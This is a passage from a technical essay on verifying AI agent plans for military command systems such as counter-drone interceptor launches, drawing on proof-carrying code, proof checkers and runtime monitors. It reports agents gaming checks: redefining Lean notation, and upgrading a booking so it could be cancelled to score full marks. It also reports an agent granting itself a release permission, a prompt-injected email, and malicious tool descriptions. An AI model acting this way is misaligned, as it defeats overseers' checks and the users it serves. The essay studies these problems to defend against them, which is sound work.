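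*Soteria* does not make clear whether these times include the solver. It describes them in one place as the delay that users experience, which should include verification. Elsewhere it describes them as the latency of the API, the service that runs the language model, which would exclude it. The second reading seems more likely. Dafny's documentation shows sample times of 0.06 to 0.19 seconds for small batches of simple proofs. Eight such batches, one for each state of a typical GPT plan, would take 0.5 to 1.5 seconds if run one after another. GPT's median planning time was 0.53 seconds, so even the low end of that range would leave almost no time for the model to write the plan.

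The only published limit on verification is 10 seconds per state. Verifying a plan with eight states could therefore take up to 80 seconds of solver time per attempt if the proofs ran in sequence. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 1.6 kilometres in that time.

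## Proof-carrying code

Soteria's solver has to find a proof for every plan, and it may run out of time first. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) have the program's supplier attach a proof that the program is safe, so the recipient only has to check the proof. They call a program with such a proof attached proof-carrying code. For an agent, the planner's side would produce both the plan and the proof, and the command system would need only a small proof checker.

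The recipient does not have to trust the supplier, because a false proof fails the check. A digital signature shows only who sent a program, not whether the program is safe.

### From safety policy to checked proof

The method has four steps:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It contains a procedure that turns any program into a verification condition, a list of permitted proof rules, and a precondition that the recipient guarantees when it starts the program.
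2. The supplier runs the procedure on the program. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction and produces one formula. If the formula is true, the program cannot break the policy.
3. The supplier finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the program.
4. The recipient computes the formula again from the program it received, and checks that the proof establishes it.

Tampering cannot get an unsafe program accepted, because the recipient recomputes the formula. Altering the program normally changes the formula, so the old proof no longer proves it. If the proof still holds, the altered program is also safe.

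For the launch in line 8 of the counter-drone plan, the verification condition requires at least one released interceptor and at least one in stock. A complete proof is short:

```
1  release == "granted"                                  test in line 7
2  release == "granted" -> allowed == 1 and stock >= 1   tool contract
3  allowed == 1 and stock >= 1                           from 1 and 2
4  1 <= allowed                                          from 3, arithmetic
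5  1 <= stock                                            from 3, arithmetic
6  1 <= allowed and 1 <= stock                           from 4 and 5
```

The checker confirms that lines 1 and 2 are known facts and that each later line follows by a permitted rule. With defect 1, the shortcut skips the test in line 7, so the proof cannot start from line 1, and no other proof exists.

### The packet-filter experiments

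Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. The operating system's kernel runs the filter on every packet. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a 16-byte working area, and write only to the working area. It also banned loops. They wrote four filters by hand for a 175 MHz processor:

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check |
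|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

Necula and Lee's proofs were about three times as large as the code. Their prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it could do so unaided, thousands of times longer than checking one took. When it couldn't, a person had to add another fact about arithmetic to the prover. The checker was only about five pages of C.

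Loops were harder to handle. Checking a 39-instruction routine with one loop took 3.6 milliseconds, but Necula and Lee had to write the loop's invariant themselves. They also warned that a proof can grow exponentially if a program has many conditionals in a row, although this didn't happen in any of their examples and a ten-line plan is too short for it to matter.

A packet filter needs only one proof and then runs on millions of packets. The filter for TCP packets ran so much faster than the usual interpreted kind that it made up for its checking time after 1,200 packets. An agent's plan, however, runs only once, so every request needs a new proof.

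### Why finding a proof takes longer than checking it

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes extensions to the Linux eBPF verifier that work in the same way. When the verifier cannot show that an operation is safe, it builds a formula stating that the program reaches the operation and that the operation is unsafe. A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that this formula contradicts itself. The kernel then checks the proof and, if it is valid, continues with the program. In one version, the verifier pauses while the solver works. In another, the compiler produces all the proofs before anyone loads the program.

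One safe program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up u bytes, and the second gets at most the remaining 800 − u. The verifier tracks the range of each number separately, as [0, 800], so it concludes that the second record might end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program. PREVAIL avoids such false alarms with a more complex analysis. Here the solver instead supplies a proof that u + (800 − u) = 800, and the verifier's own analysis stays the same. According to Cai and colleagues, such proofs let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

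The buffer proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. To find it, a prover has to choose at each step among 50 rules and many combinations of earlier results, and most choices don't lead to a proof. The checker only has to check the 33 steps that worked. It also gives the same result every time, whereas a solver can fail because the order of two facts in a query changed.

Checking can be slow, however, because some rules require the checker to do calculations. A small malicious proof could keep a carelessly designed checker running for a very long time. Keel, a new checker for these proofs, therefore limits its time and memory in proportion to the size of the input. A checker for military plans would need a similar limit, or an attacker who influenced the planner could block the checker.

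### A proof for each tool call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies proof-carrying code to agents that choose one tool call at a time. With each call, the agent submits a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof passes. Otherwise, the agent receives an error message and can try again.

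The contract contains a constraint C, which must always hold, and a model of each tool. The model D lists every state that may occur during or after a call, including changes that other people or systems cause in the meantime. From these, the Airlock forms the statement that the agent has to prove, called the obligation:

```
for every state s that matches the agent's view and satisfies C:
    at least one s' exists with D(call, s, s')
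    every s' with D(call, s, s') satisfies C
```

Without the second line, an agent could submit a call that the model does not cover. Such a call has no listed outcomes, so the claim that all its outcomes satisfy C would be trivially true.

The Airlock has to write the proof obligation itself, because an agent that could influence the wording could change it to something easier to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues note that agents have already cheated a Lean submission system by changing what its notation meant.

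Under the stated assumptions, C holds at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whichever agent sends the calls, even one that is under prompt injection or works for the enemy. In the paper's main example, an agent arranging a family's trip receives an email telling it to send their passport to a false visa office. The agent tries to obey, but no proof exists because the contract names only the consulate as a permitted recipient. The passport is therefore not sent, even if the Airlock does not recognise the attack.

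### A limit of two interceptors

Suppose the officer has released two interceptors for T17. The Airlock keeps a count, `launched`, and the constraint is `launched <= 2`. A call that sends one interceptor may leave the count unchanged or raise it by one. If the agent can see that one interceptor has already gone, the main part of its obligation looks like this in Lean:

```
example (launched later : Nat)
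    (view  : launched = 1)
    (model : later ≤ launched + 1) :
    later ≤ 2 := by omega
```

The proof is one word, `omega`, which names a Lean procedure for whole-number arithmetic. After two interceptors have launched, `view` becomes `launched = 2`. Another call could raise the count to 3, so the obligation is false and no prover can prove it.

The agent needs to see the count. Otherwise, its proof would have to cover every count the constraint permits, including 2, so the agent could not justify even the first launch.

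Ciliberto and colleagues prove that any safe rule with the same information permits only calls whose obligations are true, so a safe fixed rule for approving calls must be at least as strict as the obligations. On the family's trip, a cap of 600 euros for each of three nights keeps the total within the budget of 2,000 euros. But it rejects a trip that costs 900 euros for the first night and 500 for each of the others, even though the total is only 1,900 euros. Similarly, the limit on interceptors lets the agent send both at once or send one and wait to see what happens.

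T17 keeps moving while the agent writes its proof, so the Airlock takes regular readings and lets the agent prove that a call will remain safe for a certain number of them. Suppose that, under the model, T17 can move at most 20 metres between readings, and the agent wants an allowance of three readings. The agent can then prove that T17 will still be in the northern zone at launch only if T17 is at least 60 metres inside the border. A larger allowance gives the prover more time but rules out more launches near the border.

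The contract can also cover most of the other defects. A program with defect 1 has no valid proof if the launch tool requires a release, and one with defect 4 has none if the constraint names the northern zone. The contract can cover defect 2 only indirectly, because information flow concerns pairs of executions and C describes single states. Engineers can require the launch position to match the radar's, so that coordinates from the report fail unless they happen to be right.

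Defect 5 remains. The parties to a contract may appoint an "expert", such as a language model with a fixed prompt, whose answer counts as true. The call to `classify` fits this role. The Airlock records the answer and returns it if the agent asks again about the same evidence, so the agent cannot get "drone" by asking repeatedly. But if the first answer is wrong, every later proof relies on it.

### Checking one call instead of a whole plan

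Proving one call at a time lets the agent react to each result without having planned for it. Each proof can use actual values, such as the current number of interceptors, and needs no loop invariant because each iteration of a loop is a separate call.

The loop in defect 3 shows the drawback of this approach. It launches an interceptor at each position the radar has stored, most of which are out of date. The first two launches are within the limit and go ahead, and only the third fails. By then, both interceptors may have flown to places the drone has left. A check of the whole plan would have rejected the loop before any interceptor launched.

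The agent may also have one call accepted and then be unable to produce a proof for the next. It could ask the officer for a release, wait half a minute for the answer, and then find that it cannot produce a proof for the launch. Every call waits for its own proof, so the delays add up during the mission instead of coming before it.

Liveness is weaker too, because the Airlock cannot make the agent log the outcome. A contract can require the log entry before it counts as fulfilled. The Airlock can also end the contract by a deadline and run a closing procedure, and engineers could include the log entry in that procedure.

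Between calls, the Airlock runs a control routine. Engineers must prove in advance that this routine can preserve the constraint C from any permitted state, if necessary by closing the contract, so the Airlock does not need to look ahead. Preserving a limit on launches is simple, because nothing is launched while the routine waits. Other constraints require a reserve. Ciliberto and colleagues describe an agent that runs cloud computing jobs within a budget, where the contract must always hold back enough money to pay for shutting them down. An interceptor that needs guidance after launch would need a similar reserve of time and radio contact.

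In Necula and Lee's original method, the proof covers the whole program, and a short plan could carry such a proof. The Airlock's approach suits missions in which the agent must choose each step as it goes.

### Assumptions about the tools and the agent's isolation

The guarantee for any agent rests on seven assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's intentions. For the launch limit, they amount to the following:

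| Assumption | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The tool models cover everything that can happen | The launcher fires twice on one command |
| The control routine starts the contract safely and keeps it safe | The contract starts after three launches |
| The Airlock runs exactly the call that the agent proved | The number of interceptors changes after the check |
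| The records match the world | An interceptor flies, but its confirmation gets lost |
| The constraint expresses what people want | The limit should have covered all tracks together |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent also has the launcher's password |

Engineers can design tools to reduce some of these risks. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a payment tool that records each payment before sending the instruction, so its records include all spending even if a reply is lost. A launch tool could likewise increase its launch count before sending the command.

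The proof must also account for other people's actions. If another officer could launch interceptors that count towards the same limit, the limit might be exceeded even while the control routine waits. Engineers could not then prove that the routine is safe, so the Airlock would not start the contract. To prevent this, each contract would need its own interceptors.

Ciliberto and colleagues isolate the agent in a sandbox that can connect only to the model's provider, and only if the contract allows it. That exception matters for secret work because the provider receives everything the agent sends to the model.

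### Whether AI can write the proofs in time

Ciliberto and colleagues argue that AI is removing the labor historically spent writing specifications and proofs by hand. But they publish no figures for how often an agent finds a proof or how long it takes.

In an early attempt, *Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) asked GPT-4 to write file-handling code in Dafny, together with the conditions needed to verify it. The system attached a precondition to every dangerous function, for example that a file path must not lead out of its folder. In a single case study, GPT-4 succeeded on the first try, at a cost of about 11 cents.

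That success was limited because GPT-4 met the precondition by making the caller of its code responsible for supplying a safe file name. A plan has no caller to take on that responsibility, so a checker must prevent plans from adding their own assumptions. To check the code, the user also had to run Dafny and its solver, which are much larger than a proof checker.

Models have improved greatly since then. In 2026, teams of AI agents completed very large formal proofs, but the work took days. For a launch decision, the relevant measure is how quickly a model can prove something small.

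*Eureka* (2026), which describes a service that proves statements in Lean, gives some indication of how long finding a proof can take. Across 2,044 successful runs by single agents, waiting for the language model took up 85.8 percent of the time and calls to Lean 8.8 percent. One proof of a verification condition from ordinary software needed 23 calls to the model. A typical checking call, which can test up to 32 candidate proofs at once, averaged 26 seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 520 metres in that time. These problems are probably much harder than proving that a program obeys a limit on interceptors, but the figures don't support relying on a language model to find a new proof while a drone approaches.

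Success rates also depend on what counts as a success. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) has a fresh reviewer examine every verified proof. It reports separately how many problems an agent solved, whether the proofs used only permitted axioms, and how many proofs were covered by independent checkers. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol 360 attempts at proofs about numerical programs and rejected any submission that left a gap, added an axiom or tried to get around Lean's checker. A command system would need the same rules, because an agent that is allowed to add axioms can prove anything.

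Ordinary automation is a better choice for simple obligations. The launch limit needs only `omega`, and Necula and Lee's toy prover handled packet filters in seconds on a 1990s computer. Shah and colleagues' small proof-producing solver handled most of its queries from Dafny projects. Language models could help prove harder facts beforehand. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that each tool come with proven facts about its effects, which an agent can reuse in every call. Engineers could spend days with an AI prover on a fact such as "one command never launches more than one interceptor", and leave only the arithmetic for the moment of launch. The proof would still depend on an accurate model of the launcher.

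AI has made proofs much easier to write in advance, but no one has measured whether it can write them within seconds for the calls that agents make in practice.

### Cryptographic certificates

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a variant in which the proof is a short piece of cryptographic data. The method translates a policy into a polynomial that equals zero exactly when an action obeys the policy. "Equal" becomes a squared difference, "or" becomes multiplication, and "and" becomes addition. The rule that the number of launches x is 0, 1 or 2 becomes:

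```
x² · (x − 1)² · (x − 2)²  =  0
```

With three launches, the left side is 36, so the action breaks the rule. A cryptographic proof can show that the result is zero without revealing the values used to compute it. An ally could confirm that a launch stayed within an agreed limit without seeing any radar data.

The certificate covers only the values someone entered, so a false count would produce a valid certificate. Gabbay also points out that the certificate does not show the policy is the right one. The proposal sets out the mathematics and leaves practical questions of auditing and deployment to a full implementation.

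### Bugs in the checkers themselves

Every technique relies on some software being correct, and the amount differs a great deal:

| Technique | Software that people have to trust | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Solver-based proof | Z3, with more than 500,000 lines, and the verifier that writes its queries | Researchers have found bugs in solvers |
| Types and capabilities (TACIT) | The Scala compiler and a library of about 1,000 lines | Soundness proofs for the type system, but not yet for safe mode as a whole |
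| Static analysis in Linux | The eBPF verifier | Updates keep introducing bugs that let unsafe programs through |
| Proofs for eBPF, first checker | The verifier and about 5,000 lines of C | 13 bugs |
| Proofs for eBPF, Keel | The verifier, a C compiler, a program that writes out the C code, and formal descriptions of C and the kernel | A machine-checked proof of soundness |

Most Linux distributions let only privileged users load eBPF programs because of the verifier's past flaws. A command system has no equivalent precaution, since its checker exists to handle plans from an untrusted source.

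A small proof checker can still be unreliable. Cai and colleagues found the 13 bugs while writing a formal description of the first checker. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, it accepted certain steps without checking them, and some errors affected memory. They showed that a forged proof could make the kernel accept an unsafe program. A system that accepts proofs through a checker with such a bug is less safe than one that rejects whatever its own analysis cannot verify.

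Keel replaces this checker with one that Cai and colleagues proved correct in Lean. Each of its 164 rules for rewriting formulas has its own proof, so developers can add a rule without verifying the whole checker again. On 1,891 test proofs, Keel accepted everything that the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid proofs that the old checker had wrongly rejected. It also rejected the forged proofs. Overall, it was 1.3 times as fast as the old checker.

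Keel still depends on the eBPF verifier to generate the formula. If the verifier leaves a danger out of the formula, a valid proof does not show that the program is free of that danger. The Airlock has the same weakness, because it builds its obligations from tool models that people wrote.

Another safeguard is to run several checkers and require all of them to accept a proof, so that only one needs to be sound. Recent versions of Lean can run several together. Using several protects against bugs in individual checkers but not against a wrong proof obligation, because they would all check the same one.

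*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), which describes Amazon's system for running agents, states what each of the system's guarantees depends on. One proof shows that an agent's file tools cannot name a path outside the agent's folders. The proof covers only the text of the path, so the software has to check at run time for links that lead elsewhere. Another guarantee depends on agents being unable to forge permissions, which the build process enforces but no proof covers. A similar list for the counter-drone contract would show that the limit of two interceptors depends on Lean's checker, the Airlock and the model of the launcher, and that the identification of T17 depends on one answer from the quarantined model.

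## How much checking fits into the time available

The time budget for a request is the time between the request and the last moment when acting on it is still useful. Writing the plan, checking it, waiting for the officer and carrying out the action must all fit into that time.

### Budgets from seconds to days

In close-in air defence, the time available depends on the target's speed and distance. Suppose a drone flies towards a base at 20 metres per second, and the interceptor has to launch before the drone is within 500 metres. If the radar detects the drone at 2 kilometres, there are 75 seconds until the launch deadline. An officer who takes 30 seconds to decide leaves 45 seconds for everything else. If the radar detects the drone only at 1 kilometre, there are 25 seconds, which is less than the officer needs to decide. A missile detected at 2 kilometres and flying at 300 metres per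 second would leave 5 seconds.

Sending a surveillance drone to find a moving vehicle allows a little more time. A vehicle driving at 15 metres per second reaches a town 3 kilometres away in 200 seconds. If the drone needs 140 seconds to get there, a minute remains for the plan. In network defence, time runs out when the intruder reaches a second computer, and nobody can predict exactly when that will happen. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that isolating a computer tends to come near the end of a long investigation, so a check at run time may reject the program for a missing approval step only after all the earlier work has been done.

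Staff planning allows the most time. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the timeline for planning daily air sorties has been 72 hours for decades. Smaller planning problems take minutes. The US Air Force has timed them in its DASH trials, in which software and human staff both propose courses of action. In the second trial, staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In the third, staff took about 19 minutes and the software less than a minute, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

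These trials also show why some of the time saved should go to checking. The general who described the second trial said that some of the software's proposals would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A tool contract that lists the weather in which each sensor works would let a checker find that error. If commanders can wait one minute instead of 16, a tool that needs eight seconds leaves 52 seconds for checks. In the third trial, judges found 97 percent of the best tool's proposals viable, compared with 48 percent of the human ones, but the Air Force's account does not explain how they decided. The tools proposed options for people to consider instead of writing programs that run.

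The number of solutions to check can be a problem even when no single request is urgent. In the second trial, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, according to the Department of War. That is about one every 0.6 seconds per vendor, so a checker that takes a second per solution would fall behind unless several copies ran at once.

The Department of War promises that its Agent Network will deliver options "within seconds", which is separate from how long the commander then has to act. Since the agents scan for developments continuously, they could also prepare and check some options before anyone asks for them.

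### Adding up the delay

A planner may need several attempts before a plan passes. If attempt i takes g_i seconds to write and c_i seconds to check, the total delay after n attempts is:

```
D = (g1 + c1) + (g2 + c2) + ... + (gn + cn)
```

Suppose the planner takes 2 seconds to write a plan and the checker takes 1 second to examine it. The checker rejects the first two drafts and accepts the third. The total is 3 × (2 + 1) = 9 seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres per second comes 180 metres closer. Checking takes only 3 of the 9 seconds, so even an instant checker would leave a delay of 6 seconds.

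For the counter-drone plan, the delay D, the officer's decision and the launch must all fit into the time budget. If they do not, the easiest item to cut is the officer's time. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, because with less time the officer can become a rubber stamp. Five seconds is very little for the duty officer, who has to compare a radar track with a report. Reserving the officer's time first, and giving the planner and checker what remains, at least prevents slow software from shortening the human decision.

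### Slow cases and time limits

The useful measure of a checker's speed is the share of requests it finishes before the deadline, not its median delay. Suppose one checker takes 4 seconds on every plan, and another takes 1 second on 95 plans out of 100 and 60 seconds on the other five. The second checker has a lower median and a slightly lower average, 3.95 seconds, but if 10 seconds are available, it misses the deadline on 5 percent of plans, while the first always finishes in time. The three seconds the second checker saves on the other plans gain little, whereas a late check can lose the whole engagement.

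Language models have uneven delays of this kind. In *Soteria*'s airline tests, three quarters of GPT-5.4-mini's planning turns took at most 1.44 seconds, but the 99th percentile was 15 times the median. If 50 drones in an attack each require a plan and the delays are independent, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one plan takes longer than the 99th percentile. In a real attack the delays would probably rise together, because all the requests would reach the same servers at once.

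Retries add to the slow cases because the planner fails repeatedly on the same hard requests. After eight retries with sub-plans, 3 of Soteria's 68 requests, or about 4 percent, still lacked a verified plan. If each retry had the same 48.5 percent chance of passing as the first attempt, only about 0.3 percent would have. At 3 seconds per attempt, the nine attempts on such a request take 27 seconds and still produce no verified plan.

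A solver without a time limit makes matters worse, because it may never finish, and then no upper bound on D exists. With limits on writing and checking, the worst case is:

```
D <= n × (longest writing time + longest checking time)
```

A system that allows 3 seconds to write a program and 2 to check it can make three attempts in 15 seconds. The limit on writing matters as much as the limit on checking, since a call to a language model can also hang. The system also needs one deadline for the whole request, because a longer plan needs more proofs and a limit on each proof doesn't cap the total time. It should begin another attempt only if there is time to finish it.

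If the limit on checking is set in seconds, the same plan may pass on an idle computer and fail on a busy one. The Z3 solver can instead stop after a fixed number of internal steps, which makes the result more repeatable but the delay less predictable. A command system could use both limits, with the step limit set low enough that checks rarely reach the time limit.

### VeriGuard: proving the policy in advance

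*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) completes the slow proof before the agent starts work. A language model turns a rule written in English into a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with conditions that the function must meet. The system lists ambiguities for the user to settle, runs tests it has generated, and passes the function to Nagini, a program verifier for Python. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the function. Once the agent is working, the system only has to call the finished function before each action.

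Agent Security Bench is a civilian benchmark with ten agents in areas such as finance and driving. For agents that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard reduced the success rate of attacks from 51.9 percent without a defence to 0.0 percent, and raised the share of tasks completed from 42.1 to 63.3 percent. In a test of access to hospital records, VeriGuard made every decision correctly. In a test of web agents, it caught at least 99 percent of forbidden actions, but 5 to 9 percent of its refusals were false alarms.

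The formal proof contributed little to this success. When the researchers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, the attack rate reached zero before they added the proof. A simpler guard that asked a language model whether each action broke the rules also reduced successful attacks to zero, but agents using it completed only 40.2 percent of their tasks. The proof might still help against attacks outside the benchmark.

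At run time, a language model also has to extract the verified function's arguments, such as the recipient of a message, from the agent's text. This adds a model call to each action, and if the model extracts the wrong recipient, the function correctly applies the rule to the wrong data. The counter-drone plan avoids this step because it is already code, so ordinary software can pass the release, the source of the position and the number of launches straight to the function, which then makes a few comparisons.

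Such checks can take little time. Soteria's runtime monitor evaluates its rules on actual values and never calls a solver. In the airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, the median step took about 1 second with the monitor and about 2.5 seconds without it, because the monitor blocked wrong calls early and the model didn't have to recover from them later.

A function proved in advance, like any runtime monitor, can intervene only once the program is running. For urgent tasks, it therefore works best as a second safeguard after a quick check of the whole plan.

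### Verified parts, stored plans and cheap checks first

Verified parts such as Soteria's sub-plans reduce the number of attempts, which in the illustrative case would often save 3 or 6 seconds.

Engineers can avoid running the planner during an urgent request by storing plans in advance. *Soteria* mentions storing and reusing plans only as future work, to reduce the cost of planning. For the counter-drone task, engineers could store a plan with blanks for the track, the zone and the number of interceptors. A solver could prove in advance that the plan is safe for all values that meet certain conditions. When a request arrives, ordinary code would fill in the blanks and test the conditions, which takes almost no time.

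The stored proof is valid only for the rules, tool contracts and tools that existed when the solver found it. The system must record their versions with the plan and discard the proof when any of them changes. Somebody also has to fill in the right values, since a stored plan with `SOUTH_ZONE` in the blank has defect 4. Stored plans help only with requests that engineers foresaw, so they lose much of the flexibility that is the reason to use a language model.

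Running cheap checks first saves time on bad drafts. Parsing and looking up tool names take milliseconds, while a solver may need seconds. Suppose a 0.01-second syntax check would have rejected the first two drafts in the illustrative case. The total becomes:

```
(2 + 0.01) + (2 + 0.01) + (2 + 0.01 + 1) = 7.03 seconds
```

Stopping at the first error saves just under 2 seconds, because the accepted plan still has to pass every check and the planner still has to write three drafts. It can also lengthen the process. If a draft contains both a misspelled tool name and a missing release, the checker reports the missing release only after the planner has corrected the name. Running all the checks at once avoids this if enough processors are available.

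The planner could also write several drafts at once. If three drafts each had an independent 48.5 percent chance of passing, at least one would pass in 86 percent of cases, after 3 seconds instead of up to 9. The real figure would be lower, because drafts for a hard request tend to fail together. The method also needs three times the computing power, which may not be available during an attack by many drones.

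### Repairing a rejected plan or refusing the request

After a rejection, CaMeLoT and Soteria report the error to the planner so that it can repair the plan, and Soteria adds advice for that type of error. SPA allows only one attempt.

Girrens and Wang give a security reason for this. If the planner receives the checker's verdict, it can keep revising an unsafe plan until a version passes, and an attacker can use this repeated planning to influence the result. They also consider attackers who control a tool's name or description, which the planner may read before it writes anything. A malicious description could push the planner towards a harmful plan, and the checker's messages would help it find a version that the rules allow.

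Revision does no harm if the checker is sound and the specification is complete, because every plan that passes satisfies the specification. It can do harm when the specification has a gap. Suppose one draft in 100 is a bad plan that passes because of the gap, and the checker rejects all the others. A single attempt then lets a bad plan through 1 percent of the time, and allowing up to nine attempts raises that to about 9 percent. Helpful error messages could raise it further. For example, a message that the launch position must derive from the radar might lead the planner to the averaged position, which Soteria's rule fails to catch.

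Models do find such ways around rules. In one of Soteria's comparison runs without protection, the policy allowed cancellation of business-class bookings, so the agent upgraded a booking to business class, cancelled it, and received full marks from the benchmark.

The argument for repair is that allowing only one attempt means refusing many legitimate requests. In Soteria's tests with sub-plans, a single attempt would have left 35 of the 68 planning turns without a verified plan. Nikolaou and colleagues add that a false alarm often adds only one more round of planning, which takes 3 seconds in the illustrative case. No tool has returned anything before the plan runs, so an enemy's report cannot reach the planner through the error message.

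VeriGuard provides some evidence on what makes feedback dangerous. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses to a forbidden action, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a forbidden action | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Block the action | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the forbidden tool call | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
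| Explain the violation and block the tool call | 0.0% | 63.3% |

Explaining the violation to the agent allowed attacks to succeed only when nothing blocked the call. When the call was blocked, the explanation increased the number of completed tasks without allowing attacks to succeed. These agents choose their actions one at a time, so the results apply only loosely to whole plans. They still support letting agents repair rejected plans, as long as every new version has to pass the same check.

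For a weapon, the system's response to a rejected draft could depend on the fault. The planner can correct an ordinary mistake, such as a misspelled tool name, without the officer seeing it. A draft that launches without a release may also be a mistake, but it may mean that something has influenced the planner. The system could allow one repair of such a draft and tell the officer about it. It should keep all rejected drafts, because a plan that passes on the seventh attempt is more suspicious than one that passes on the first.

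### What to do when time runs out

If the checker reaches its deadline without an answer, the system can reject the plan. Soteria's normal mode instead falls back on the partly verified plan and warns the model about the rules it could not prove. This may be acceptable for airline bookings, where the runtime monitor can block a call and the customer can wait. In the counter-drone plan, if the monitor blocks the launch, the drone is still in the air and there is less time to respond.

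Refusing to act is safe when a request concerns an email or a payment, because nothing happens and the user can try again. In defence, an attacking drone arrives whether or not the plan passes the check, and an intruder keeps moving through a network while the system waits for a proof. In the VeriGuard tests, ending the task after each violation stopped every attack, but the agents completed no tasks. An enemy who could reliably cause rejections or timeouts, for example by sending many drones at once, could disable the defence without getting a bad plan accepted.

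Proposed laws make a similar exception for urgent defence. A July 2026 bill would require human oversight of intentionally lethal AI weapons but exempt missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). ARI would exclude time-critical defensive systems from its five-second minimum. These exceptions concern the human decision, so they don't justify skipping an automatic check that takes milliseconds.

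Whether to run a plan whose check has timed out depends on what each error would cost. Let p be the probability that the plan is bad, W the harm if a bad plan runs, and M the harm if a good plan does not. Running the plan causes less expected harm only if:

```
p × W < (1 − p) × M        or        p < M / (M + W)
```

If shooting down an airliner would be 100 times worse than letting a drone through, a plan whose check has timed out should run only if the chance that it is defective is below about 1 percent. The planner's usual defect rate is a poor estimate of that chance, because the plans that time out are often unusual. Nobody can settle the relative harms and the chance of a defect in the last few seconds, so commanders have to choose a fallback beforehand for each kind of task, to be used when a check times out.

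For the counter-drone task, a reasonable fallback is a short, fully verified program that keeps tracking T17, alerts the officer and leaves the launch to manual controls. If the officer needs 20 seconds to use those controls, the checker's deadline must be 20 seconds earlier. If the total time available is too short to write and check even one plan, the system should use a stored, verified plan from the start.

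In network defence, the fallback can be an action that staff can undo, such as cutting a computer off from the internet for ten minutes while the check continues. The incident response team would have to approve this in advance to comply with the rule on human approval. For tomorrow's air sorties, the checker can have more time.

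## What no check before execution can establish

Suppose the checker accepts the counter-drone plan in time, and the commander reasons that the plan passed, so it is safe to run. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Nothing acts on the world except through a checked plan.
2. The checker is sound.
3. The tool contracts match what the tools really do.
4. The specification covers everything that matters.
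5. The facts behind the plan are true, and stay true until it has finished acting.

The check itself establishes only a conditional statement. If A stands for the assumptions about tools and facts, and φ for the specification, the statement is:

```
A  ⇒  every execution of the plan satisfies φ
```

No analysis of the plan can show that A is true, or that φ rules out every serious harm. The chance that at least one premise fails is at most the sum of the chances that each fails. If misidentification causes 2 percent of launches to target the wrong kind of aircraft, even a perfect checker won't reduce that percentage.

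### Nothing runs unchecked

An action can bypass a rule if engineers attach the rule to the wrong set of tools. In the simulated evacuation missions of Kekatos and colleagues, one rule kept casualty records off computers outside the approved medical network. The monitor did not apply this rule to the three tools that created records, copied them and wrote summaries, though each could also put a record somewhere new. An agent that could not send a record to a forbidden computer could therefore copy it there. An audit of the tools, a test that reordered the calls, and a live agent that happened to use the same order each exposed part of the problem.

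The agent could also call the tools that grant authority. It gave itself permission to release a record, which satisfied the rule requiring permission. The researchers fixed this by recording who had granted each permission and ignoring any that came from the agent.

Suppose the counter-drone plan can also use a tool called `redirect_interceptor`, which sends an interceptor already on patrol to a new target. A release rule that names only `send_interceptor` does not cover it. Staff should instead write a rule that no interceptor may fly at a track without a release for that track, whichever tool sends it. Engineers can then test every tool that can send an interceptor at a track. Kekatos and colleagues added a test of this kind for tools that place records. It uses each tool to try to put a record somewhere forbidden, and passes only if the attempt is refused.

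This makes the premise fairly secure for a short list of known tools. The premise fails if one of those tools can run arbitrary commands, or if the agent has a network connection that nobody listed.

### A sound checker and accurate contracts

Engineers can do more about the checker's soundness than about the other premises. Checkers have had serious bugs, but engineers can write a machine-checked proof that a small checker is sound.

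It is harder to ensure that tool contracts hold, because they also describe hardware, radio links and people. Suppose the contract for `read_radar` guarantees a position within 50 metres of the true one, and this holds for 999 readings in 1,000. A solver treats the guarantee as always true, so its proof does not cover the remaining reading. If the radar's error almost never reaches 200 metres, engineers can guarantee that distance instead. The proof then covers more of the radar's actual readings, but the checker has to reject launches close to the edge of the zone.

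Software can also test a contract during execution, as Soteria does, but such a test cannot tell whether an answer from `classify` was right.

### Harms that nobody wrote a rule about

The correct counter-drone plan may launch wherever the drone is inside the zone. If the drone is over a school, the wreckage falls on the school. The plan has still followed every rule, because no rule covers what is below the drone. A rule can also be wrong because it is based on a misreading of the order.

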